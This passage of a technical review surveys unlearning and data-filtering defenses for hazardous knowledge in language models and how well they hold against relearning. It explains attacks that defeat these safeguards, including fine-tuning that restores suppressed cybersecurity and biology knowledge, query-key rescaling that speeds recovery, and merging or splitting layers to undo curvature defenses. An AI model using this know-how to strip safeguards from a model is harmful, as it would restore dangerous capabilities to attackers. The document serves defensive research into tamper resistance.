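For comparison, adding random noise to every MLP weight in the original model moved the weights by about 404, some 15 times as far as RMU. Cybersecurity accuracy fell only to 56.2%, a smaller drop than RMU caused. The noise also did more general damage, lowering MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 74.0%, whereas RMU lowered it only to 78.2%.

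RMU's change looks larger when measured per edited weight. The model has 48 layers, each with three MLP matrices of equal size, so the three matrices RMU edited hold one forty-eighth of the MLP weights. A distance of 26.3 spread over those weights is a typical change of about 0.0018 per weight, nearly half the noise's standard deviation of 0.004. The total distance doesn't show that RMU changed these weights substantially and left the rest unchanged.

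No one appears to have published a measurement of how far RR moves a language model's weights. The low rank of its corrections doesn't limit their size, because the entries of *B* and *A* can be large. The weights plausibly move only a short distance because RR trains for only 150 steps, but this is a guess.

### Why a small update suggests suppression

A model acquires its knowledge over a very long training run. A defense that edits three matrices, or trains low-rank corrections for 20 minutes, has little opportunity to remove thousands of facts one by one. Blocking many facts together takes a much simpler change, and the weights that the defense doesn't modify still hold whatever they held before. The recovery experiments support this argument for RMU.

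But distance can mislead in both directions. If a model stored a fact in a handful of weights, setting those weights to zero would erase the fact while barely moving the model. A long move, on the other hand, can change nothing. Take a tiny network with two neurons that computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x| .$$

A network can compute |*x*| with two neurons whose input weights are 1 and −1. Swapping these weights moves them a distance of √8 ≈ 2.8, and the network still computes |*x*|. Halfway between the two versions, both input weights are zero, so the output is zero for every *x*. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore be far apart, with a barrier between them. Rescaling one layer and compensating in the next also moves the weights without changing the output.

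Therefore, neither a large distance between the original and trained weights nor a barrier between them can prove that the harmful computation was removed. They might still predict removal in practice, if training methods that move the weights far also tend to erase more.

### Distance and resistance in image classifiers

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this prediction on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. The retrained models gave them the baseline that studies of hazardous knowledge usually lack.

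The main experiment used a network of about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network then had to unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Ordinary ones would not have worked as a test, because a classifier gets them right even if it never trained on those pictures. The unlearned models were then fine-tuned on the retain set alone.

The model retrained from scratch labeled a little under half of the 500 forgotten pictures correctly, and fine-tuning hardly changed that. Several unlearned models started near the same level but rose to almost 100%, although the fine-tuning included none of them. The retrained model's result shows that these labels can't be learned from the retain set, so the unlearned models must have kept them in their weights.

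One of the methods that failed this way was a version of circuit breakers that applied a loss like RR's at two layers of the classifier. This is the closest thing to a relearning test of RR against a proper baseline. The evidence is still indirect, because remembering the labels of particular pictures is very different from being able to write harmful instructions.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods most vulnerable to relearning, including circuit breakers, had moved the weights only a short way. Methods that had moved them farther generally resisted better. To test the idea, they designed methods that create distance on purpose:

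- Weight Distortion adds random noise to all the weights and then trains on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding the model for moving away from its original weights.

Both resisted relearning much better than the existing methods, but they also lowered accuracy on new pictures. In general, the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy.

Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance better than barriers do. A barrier did separate the original model from the one retrained from scratch and from some of the more resistant unlearned models, and there was none for SCRUB, a vulnerable method that trains the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original's. But a third new method, which trains for a barrier directly, produced a large barrier while moving the weights only a short distance, and it resisted less well than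 the two methods that moved them farther.

Weight Distortion never uses the forget set. It damages everything the network has learned and then repairs only what it can using the retain set, so it is a partial version of retraining from scratch. The distance the weights moved may therefore be a sign that the method rebuilt much of the network, and the rebuilding may have removed the labels. If so, moving the weights just as far without rebuilding anything would not help.

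Quantization, which stores weights with less precision to save memory, can also erase small weight changes. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization alone restored unlearned knowledge in language models. For example, if quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.501 to 0.503 becomes 0.50 in either case, so the edit disappears. Their own image classifiers did not have this problem. They suspect that language models are vulnerable because unlearning changes each of their many weights so little.

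### Which weights move in language models

Distance predicts much less in language models. Chen and colleagues compared 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models that had been trained on TOFU's fictional authors. They ranked the models by how far their weights had moved and by how much forgotten text a relearning attack brought back. The correlation between the rankings was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that moved farther always recovered less. It weakened to −0.10 when they left out their own method.

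In the one-billion-parameter model, RMU moved the weights slightly farther than NPO (0.77 compared with 0.75). But relearning attacks raised the amount of forgotten text that could be extracted by an average of 0.42 after RMU and only 0.12 after NPO, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues argue that the location of a change matters more than its size. For a layer that computes *y* = *Wx*, the gradient that fine-tuning uses to adjust one weight is

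$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_j .$$

If the input *x*ⱼ is zero on all of the attacker's text, the gradient is zero and the weight keeps the value the defense gave it. A defense should therefore last longer if it edits weights whose inputs are active on the forget set and inactive on other text. An attacker with some forget-set text can still change those weights, because that text activates their inputs.

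They turned this idea into a score that compares where an update is concentrated with where each set's important weights are. The score's correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 when they excluded their own method. But it mostly distinguishes pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from methods like RMU that make many small changes. It ranks the small-change methods only roughly.

Their own pruning method lowered the Qwen model's cybersecurity accuracy to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retain-set text did not raise it again. But the method also lowered MMLU accuracy by 12 points, and it missed much of the cybersecurity knowledge, since 42.9% is still far above chance.

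### Partway to the unlearned model

The straight path between two models can also show how forgetting develops as the weights change. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) tested models along the path from the original weights to the unlearned ones. One of their benchmarks, MUSE, has models forget books or news articles, then separately measures whether they can reproduce the text and whether they can answer questions about its content.

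Along the path, the mixed models often behaved much like the original until the weights had moved a certain distance, after which they forgot much more. Their ability to reproduce the text declined before their knowledge of the content did. Cheng and Amiri summarize this as suppressing first and unlearning later.

This order describes positions on a line and may not match the stages of training, which can follow a curved route and never pass through the mixed models. Still, the finding suggests that a weak defense could stop a model from quoting a text while leaving most of its information about the text usable. Testing only for quotation would then make the defense look much better than it is.

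The later stage, which Cheng and Amiri describe as deeper forgetting, could be either removal or stronger suppression. They observed it in the models' answers, and both could have the same effect there. If a defense adds junk to the activations, moving along the path makes the junk grow until it masks the signal. Accuracy could then stay high for a while and drop suddenly while the knowledge stays intact.

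They also compared unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set. On the measures of forgetting, no method except NPO produced models smoothly connected to the retrained ones, even when general performance was similar. They infer that most unlearning methods work by a different mechanism from retraining. This is consistent with suppression, but as the two-neuron network shows, a barrier can also separate models that do the same thing.

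On one smooth path between two RMU models, scores for forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage moved from one end of its scale to the other. Models that are close together and equally accurate can evidently differ in how much they reveal about the text they were meant to forget.

Cheng and Amiri averaged several models along a smooth path between unlearned models, and the average resisted relearning better than a standard NPO model. This need not conflict with Siddiqui and colleagues' work, because they studied the path back to the original model, while Cheng and Amiri's path joins unlearned models to one another. A defense could do well on both measures if it had a wide region of good unlearned models far from the original.

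### Why relearning reverses the largest changes first

Xiao and colleagues give the most detailed account of why relearning is so fast. They studied changes in the activations rather than the weights. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they recorded the MLP outputs on forget-set text and used PCA to find the directions **v**₁, **v**₂, and so on, in decreasing order of the variance σₖ² along each direction **v**ₖ. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

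They then measured how much of the change made by unlearning falls along each direction, and how much of it a relearning attack reverses. Write *o*ₖ, *u*ₖ and *r*ₖ for the activation's component along **v**ₖ in the original, unlearned and relearned models. Then

$$\text{change ratio}_k = \frac{|u_k - o_k|}{\sum_j |u_j - o_j|}, \qquad \text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{u_k - r_k}{u_k - o_k} .$$

Suppose a component is 10 in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning. Its recovery ratio is (2 − 9)/(2 − 10) = 0.875, so relearning has reversed 87.5% of the change.

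Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components and left the minor ones nearly unchanged. Relearning then reversed the changes to the dominant components most completely, often by more than 90%. The pattern held for RMU, NPO, gradient ascent and MLP Breaking. It also held for unlearning with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64, so it doesn't depend on changing all the weights.

An example shows why dominant changes reverse easily. Suppose two texts about hacking produce the activations *a* = (10, 1, 0) and *a′* = (10, 0, 1). The first component represents their common subject, and the second and third each represent a fact specific to one text. A training step on the first text changes a weight matrix by an amount proportional to *ga*ᵀ, where *g* is the gradient at the layer's output. The step's effect on any text is proportional to the dot product of that text's activation with *a*, which is 101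 for the first text and 100 for the second, so it affects both almost equally.

This shared component helps a defense, because training on some hazardous text also suppresses the rest. It helps an attacker just as much, because fine-tuning on one text moves the weights back along that component and restores access to another. This would explain why retraining on some forgotten facts brings back others.

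RR's loss seems open to the same problem. If an original activation of (10, 1) changes to (−0.1, 1), the new activation is perpendicular to the original, since 10 × (−0.1) + 1 × 1 = 0. This satisfies the forget term, although the minor second component hasn't changed. Xiao and colleagues did not test RR, but they found that MLP Breaking, which has a very similar loss, changes dominant components more than minor ones.

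### An estimate of how fast each component returns

Xiao and colleagues also derive the pattern mathematically. They assume that each relearning step reverses a share of the remaining change along **v**ₖ, and that this share is proportional to σₖ². After *T* steps, the recovery ratio is then approximately

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T) ,$$

where *c* is a positive constant that depends on the training. With *c* = 1 and *T* = 5, a component with a variance of 1 has recovered by 1 − e⁻⁵ ≈ 99%. A component with a variance of 0.01 has recovered by only 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 5%.

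In this formula, a minor component returns slowly, but it does return. The second component would take about 460 steps to reach 99%, 100 times as many as the first. The result therefore applies to attackers who can run only a limited number of steps. It describes how long a change lasts and doesn't establish that the model has lost any knowledge.

They also argue that even patient attackers would struggle. Minor components tend to encode details specific to one text, so the gradients from different texts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel when training averages them. If this is right, training on related text can't restore the details of a text the attacker doesn't have. But they assume, without measuring it, that minor components share little between texts.

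The derivation also uses a linear approximation, treating activations as changing in proportion to the weights, which is accurate only for small changes. RMU and RR can both alter activations drastically, so the approximation may be poor for them. The proof also assumes that RMU's target vector is small compared with the dominant components, but Dang and colleagues found that RMU works only when its target is large relative to the layer's normal activations. The measured recovery ratios are therefore better evidence about RMU than the theory is.

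### Aiming at the minor components

If dominant changes are easy to reverse, a defense should make its changes elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues propose minor component unlearning, which removes the dominant part of each activation before calculating the loss:

$$P(\mathbf{h}) = (I - VV^{\top})\,\mathbf{h} .$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the columns of *V* are the directions to remove: the direction of the average activation and the leading principal components. The cybersecurity experiments removed 32 directions in total. MLP Breaking then has to make *P*(**h**) perpendicular to its original value, so it can no longer satisfy the loss by changing only the dominant components.

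Their best results combine this with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), a technique that Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025. CIR leaves the loss alone and filters each weight update. The ordinary update for a matrix is proportional to *ga*ᵀ. CIR removes the dominant components from both vectors, using one projection for each:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(P_g\, g)(P_a\, a)^{\top} ,$$

where η is the learning rate. In the example of the two hacking texts, filtering leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose dot product is zero. A step on one text no longer affects the other, so fine-tuning on the second text doesn't undo what the defense did to the first. The filter should also protect ordinary abilities, since harmless text shares many of the dominant components.

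Xiao and colleagues ran the split test on these combinations, using WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6% on those questions and 65.1% on MMLU. In the table, SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on the loss.

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | MMLU before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
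| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

The combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and minor components barely lowered MMLU scores. Most of its improvement over plain MLP Breaking came from CIR, which lowered accuracy after retraining by 18.6 points. Targeting minor components with the loss lowered it by another 5.6 points. CIR with SAM did slightly better than CIR with minor components on these questions, but worse on biology.

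The held-out group had only about 40 cybersecurity questions, so differences of a few points are unreliable. The gap between 55.8% and 31.6% is much larger, and the combined method also did well on biology questions and on the dates of historical events. Adding minor components to CIR generally reduced recovery in Gemma and Qwen models too.

Removing the same number of random or middle-ranking directions from the loss, instead of the dominant ones, left accuracy after retraining at about 37%, no better than CIR alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding the dominant directions specifically, as the theory predicts.

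Xiao and colleagues also tried what they regard as a stronger attack, designed for this defense. The attacker has the original model and trains the defended one to reproduce the original's activations on some of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on the other forgotten facts reached only 28.7%, compared with 31.6% after ordinary retraining, so matching activations apparently recovered the knowledge no better.

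The researchers ran ordinary retraining for up to 100 passes through the attacker's data and recorded the highest smoothed accuracy it reached. This is a serious attack, but it uses one kind of data and a limited amount of training. They did not test jailbreaks or quantization, and a defense that resists fine-tuning may still fail against the right prompt, as Le and colleagues' password-locked models did.

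## Whether missing information guarantees durability

Most relearning tests lack a baseline model that never learned the material, but researchers have built such models for hazardous biology by filtering the training data. In early tests, these models withstood far more fine-tuning than models protected by circuit breakers. However, a mathematical argument from 2026 shows that missing information alone can't guarantee durability, and an experiment on the same filtered models suggests that their resistance depends heavily on how the attacker trains them.

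### Leaving the material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology before training. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and the filter flagged any training document that contained two or more of them. A small classifier could then restore flagged documents that looked harmless, using less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% of those in the final phase.

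They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without. They stopped training at the point where a model trained without filtering scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on that test.

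O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs updated all the weights, and two trained LoRA adapters. The filtered models resisted the attacks throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues claim a more than tenfold improvement over existing post-training defenses.

One of those defenses was circuit breaking, which they applied to the unfiltered model at six layers. When they fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles, the circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. As with RMU and arithmetic, the articles could hardly have supplied the answers, so the model must have kept most of its hazardous knowledge. This is some of the most direct evidence that RR's loss suppresses knowledge, although here the loss targeted biology texts instead of harmful answers.

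Filtered models can still use hazardous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each one with a paper abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, while models with circuit breakers failed. Fine-tuning a model before supplying the abstract defeated every defense, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as a blunt instrument because its classifier removes text based on the knowledge it contains, which only approximates the dangerous abilities that developers want to prevent. It reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, but still recommends further safeguards.

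### Distilling into a fresh network

Training from scratch on filtered data is expensive and requires labeling the data first. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative that uses distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher" model.

They first tested whether perfect behavior is enough to prevent fast relearning. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an oracle model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

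All three models behaved alike before the attack, so the difference must have come from their weights. The bilingual model still had some of its Korean ability, while the fresh student could only have learned what was present in the oracle's outputs.

In practice a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. The fresh students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

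RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic, where the goal was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The RMU teacher scored 62% on the retained problems and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation depends on how well the teacher separates the retained skills from the forgotten ones. A teacher that still has some of the unwanted ability can pass it on to the student.

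Their cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N .$$

Here *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. The strongest setting matched the robustness of perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels. Like Weight Distortion in image classifiers, UNDO changes the weights a lot, but it also rebuilds the network by distilling from a model that no longer shows the unwanted ability. The main experiments used small models and broad skills such as Korean, so they are weaker evidence about removing specific facts from a large model.

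### Information and recovery time

Filtering and distillation both try to produce weights that contain no information about the unwanted material. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model with such weights would necessarily be slow to relearn that material. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, which defined removal in terms of mutual information.

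Mutual information can be written as the difference between two uncertainties:

$$I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A) ,$$

where *H*(*B*) is the uncertainty about *B*, and *H*(*B* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once *A* is known. If the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, the uncertainty is one bit. A model's activation has one bit of information about the answer if it settles the matter, and zero if both answers remain equally likely whatever the activation is.

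The argument covers two kinds of information. The first is the information that the released weights contain about the harmful dataset. Complete filtering makes this zero when the harmful texts are an independent sample, because training never used them, but the model may still have learned much of the background from harmless textbooks. The second is the information that a model's internal representation contains about the correct answers. When this is zero, no decoder can do better than guessing, which is a much stronger condition than the failure of a particular probe.

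Recovery time is the number of training updates an attacker needs. If *L*(θₜ) is the loss on the attacker's data after *t* updates, and ε is the loss at which the attack counts as successful, then

$$\tau = \min\{t : L(\theta_t) \le \epsilon\} .$$

Rosati and colleagues use the expected loss for an attack with random elements. Mutual information describes the model at release, but recovery time also depends on how the weights respond to training.

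Two models can retain the same information about harmful training data but take different amounts of time to recover the harmful behavior. Consider a model with a single weight that starts at zero and trains on one harmful example whose label is +1 or −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight moves to +0.5 or −0.5. Each harmless example that follows has the label 0 and halves the weight, leaving it at about ±0.0005 after ten examples. The model's output is then close to zero, but the weight's sign still matches the harmful label. Moving the harmful example to the end of training would leave the same information in the weight but shorten the recovery time.

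### Rewriting a model without changing its outputs

Attention works by comparing vectors called queries and keys. The model multiplies a query *q* by a key *k* to decide how much one token should draw on another. If someone multiplies all the queries by 8 and divides all the keys by 8, every product stays the same:

$$(8q)\cdot(k/8) = q\cdot k .$$

The rewritten model therefore gives the same outputs, apart from tiny rounding errors. Its activations elsewhere, and any information they contain, are also unchanged. But gradient descent updates the weights separately, and it now takes different steps.

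Suppose a single query weight and a single key weight both equal 1, and training raises their product with a learning rate of 0.001. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Without rescaling, one step moves both weights to 1.001, which raises the product by about 0.002. Rescaling the weights to 8 and 0.125 leaves their product at 1, but one step then moves them to 8.000125 and 0.133. This raises the product by about 0.064, 32 times as much.

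For plain gradient descent, rescaling by a factor α has exactly the same effect as training the original model with different learning rates. It divides the learning rate for the query weights by α² and multiplies the one for the key weights by α², so α = 8 changes each by a factor of 64. Rescaling can speed up an attack or slow it down, because a learning rate that is too high makes training overshoot.

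The consequence for guarantees is simple. Suppose a developer proves that a certain amount of missing information always forces an attacker to make at least 1,000 updates. Rewriting the model doesn't change the information, so the guarantee has to cover every rewritten version as well. If one version recovers in 40 updates, the guarantee can promise no more than 40. In general, a bound *B* that depends only on information must satisfy

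$$B \le \min_{\text{rewritings}} \tau .$$

This ceiling would be harmless if every rewriting of a model without the information were slow to train.

### From zero information to full recovery in one step

Rosati and colleagues rule out that hope with a deliberately simple example. The input *X* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is *X* itself. The model outputs *aX*, and its single weight *a* is 0 at release. Its output is then 0 for both inputs, so it contains no information about the answer. The loss on any example is

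$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 .$$

At *a* = 0 the slope of this loss is −1. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves the weight to 0 − (−1) = 1, and the model now answers every question correctly.

Filtering can produce the same situation. The weight *a* might keep its starting value of 0 while harmless data trains the model's other weights, which handle useful tasks. The released weights are then independent of the harmful data, and the attack doesn't affect the useful abilities. Any guarantee that covers this example and relies only on zero information can therefore be no stronger than one update.

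Recovery is so quick because the input already contains everything the task needs, and the model lacks only a multiplier. A slightly larger model, which outputs *abX*, shows that recovery also depends on the released weights. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one step again gives perfect answers. If both are 0, both gradients are zero and plain gradient descent never changes the weights. The two versions have the same outputs and both have zero information. An attacker could still make the stuck version trainable by slightly changing a weight by hand.

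A less artificial case used Pythia-160M, a small language model, with its weights frozen. An added output layer gave every news article the same representation, so the representation held no information about the article's topic. With one scaling of the frozen weights, a single update was typically enough to reach 70% accuracy. At a scale of 0.02, reaching it took about 306 updates, and at 0.015, 500 updates were not enough. An attacker who raises the learning rate to match the smaller scale recovers the accuracy exactly as fast as before.

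### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then applied the query-key rescaling to the released Deep Ignorance models, comparing the unfiltered model with the most strictly filtered one. The attack trained all the weights by plain gradient descent on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions, four at a time, in one pass of 293 updates. They set aside another 100 questions for testing and ran each attack with three random orders of the training questions.

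| Model | Rescaling | Median updates to first reach 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | None | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Queries × 8, keys ÷ 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Queries ÷ 24, keys × 24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. On the held-out questions, rescaling closed more than half of the gap, but the filtered model still scored six points lower. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had lost no information.

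The slowed unfiltered model is a useful warning about relearning tests, but rescaling would make a poor defense. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) discusses a similar trick, in which a developer scales one layer up and the next down. An attacker can find the imbalance by inspecting the sizes of the weights, then reverse it.

A smaller experiment shows that slow recovery can be a misleading sign of how much an unlearned model has lost. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles, then scrubbed its ability to tell two of the topics apart. The scrubbed model took an average of 252 updates to recover, while a version that had never learned the task needed only 75. If recovery time measured missing information, the scrubbed model would have lost more than it had learned. Rosati and colleagues tried rescaling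 the scrubbed model in one run, and its recovery time fell from 280 updates to 25. The two models aren't perfectly comparable, because the version that had never learned the task was also much worse at the topics the scrubbed model kept.

### How far the result reaches

The mathematical result is solid, since one counterexample disproves a universal guarantee. The experiment on Deep Ignorance supports a narrower conclusion than some of the paper's language suggests. In the introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular way the weights represent the model. Later they limit the conclusion to "these runs and budget" and say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

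With only 100 held-out questions, the sampling error on each accuracy is about five percentage points. The three runs used the same questions, so averaging them doesn't reduce this error. The six-point gap between the rescaled filtered model and the unfiltered one could be due to chance, and the nine-point gain from rescaling the filtered model is almost as uncertain.

The comparison also tests a faster version of only the filtered model. By the paper's reasoning, an attacker would look for the fastest version of each model, but none of the four conditions tries to speed up the unfiltered one. If it were sped up too, it might again be the faster of the two. Both models also trained at a single learning rate, and a different rate for each might have changed the ranking without any rescaling.

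The choice of training data also matters. O'Brien and colleagues trained on biology documents and tested on questions, after removing the easily guessed ones. Rosati and colleagues trained on the questions themselves, which can teach a model the benchmark's shortcuts, such as the tendency of correct answers to be longer. The unscaled filtered model scored 45.3% on held-out questions, about the score you would get by choosing the longest answer. Deeb and Roger also found that some WMDP questions overlap, so a random split can put related questions in both the training and held-out sets. Higher held-out accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the filtered model has gained general knowledge of hazardous biology.

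Removing information from a model can stop an attacker from extracting facts they don't have, but it can't stop an attacker who has the facts from teaching them to the model. The attacker in the one-step example has data that determines the right answers, and recovery time measures how quickly the model learns from that data. Training on it, however fast, can't produce unrelated facts that the model never learned, as Deeb and Roger showed with invented birthdays.

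### Filtering under other attacks

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, another paper led by Rosati, shows how much an ordinary change in learning rate can matter. The paper reports fine-tuning the strictly filtered Deep Ignorance model with AdamW, a standard training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was only 47.6% after 510 steps, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it passed 60% after about 126 steps.

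At the higher rate, Llama-3.1-8B defended with RR, RMU or RepNoise took only 23 to 33 steps to pass 60%, compared with 10 for the undefended Llama. Filtering still did best of these methods, but the base models differ and Llama started with greater general ability, so part of the filtered model's delay may not be due to filtering.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared filtering with other methods on models they had trained themselves, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. As an attack, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, tuning the learning rate and schedule separately for each. They counted the training tokens each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did before any attack. The filtered model with one billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens, and applying RMU to it raised this to 150,000.

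Their own method suppresses the subject while the model is still learning everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the requirement for filtering alone. The advantage over filtering was 3 times in the smallest model they tested and grew with model size.

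These figures measure something different from the 305 million tokens that the Deep Ignorance models withstood, so the two can't be compared directly, despite the large gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary before it learns many facts. On medical questions, the suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one until the end of the longest attack. Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is still tiny, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Their method makes an attack require more training, but not enough to make it impractical.

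### Guarantees that constrain the attack

If information at release can't bound recovery time, a guarantee has to limit how much progress training can make. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tries to do this through curvature, which is how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, large steps overshoot, so the attacker has to use a small learning rate. If curvature is extreme, steps small enough to avoid overshooting are too small to be useful.

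The paper's method, SpecDef, greatly increases how much a few weight matrices stretch their input in the directions they already stretch most. It then adds layers that cancel the change, so the model's outputs stay the same. When the stretching was increased 10,000-fold, fine-tuning an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B broke the model at every learning rate tested, usually within about 10 steps.

This is the query-key trick turned into a defense, and a knowledgeable attacker can undo it. The simplest way, which the paper concedes, is to merge the added layers back into the ones they cancel. The paper also proves a more general limit. An attacker can split each layer into *k* layers and thereby reduce the largest stretching factor *M* to

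$$M^{1/k} .$$

With *M* = 10,000 and *k* = 4, the factor falls to 10. The model becomes about four times as deep, so the attack takes more compute, but many attackers could still carry it out. The method may still help against people who fine-tune a model carelessly, without trying to defeat its safeguards.

According to Rosati and colleagues, a stronger guarantee would have to limit an attacker's progress at every point along every permitted course of training, because a model's response to updates changes as its weights change. Measuring curvature at release doesn't establish such a guarantee either. They point to their other 2026 work, which provides guarantees for curvature control, but only for attacks that meet stated assumptions.

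### What a durability claim must specify

The claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is too vague to test. Results on filtered models differ because each test gave the attacker different tools.

| Test | Training data | Optimizer and learning rate | Budget | Result for the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology documents | One learning rate, all weights or LoRA | 10,000 steps | Resisted throughout |
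| *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* | WMDP biology data | AdamW, several learning rates | 510 steps | Passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest rate |
| Rosati and colleagues | WMDP biology questions | Plain gradient descent, one learning rate | 293 steps | 45.3% on held-out questions, or 54.0% after rescaling |
| Glarou and Jaggi | PubMed papers | Learning rate and schedule tuned for each model | Enough to match the unfiltered model | Matched it after about 100,000 tokens |

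A usable claim of durability has to specify the attack, including the training data and which weights the attacker may change. It also has to specify the optimizer and the range of learning rates, because tripling the rate changed the outcome for the same filtered model. The budget should cover the search for good settings as well as the final training run. Finally, the claim has to define success, preferably using held-out facts, and state how many random orders the developer tried.

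A durability claim must also state what the attacker may do to the model before training. Most evaluations don't, and in effect assume that the attacker trains the weights exactly as released. Rescaling queries and keys takes no data and only one pass over the weights, so a claim about determined attackers should allow it and report the fastest attack found. The comparison model should be treated the same way, because a defense shouldn't get credit for a difference that disappears once the attacker tunes both models.

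The original Deep Ignorance result is still informative within its test conditions. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on hazardous biology documents, at one learning rate and without rescaling. Nobody appears to have repeated that longer attack on rescaled versions of both models with a proper search over learning rates. Doing so would show how much of the advantage comes from the missing knowledge.
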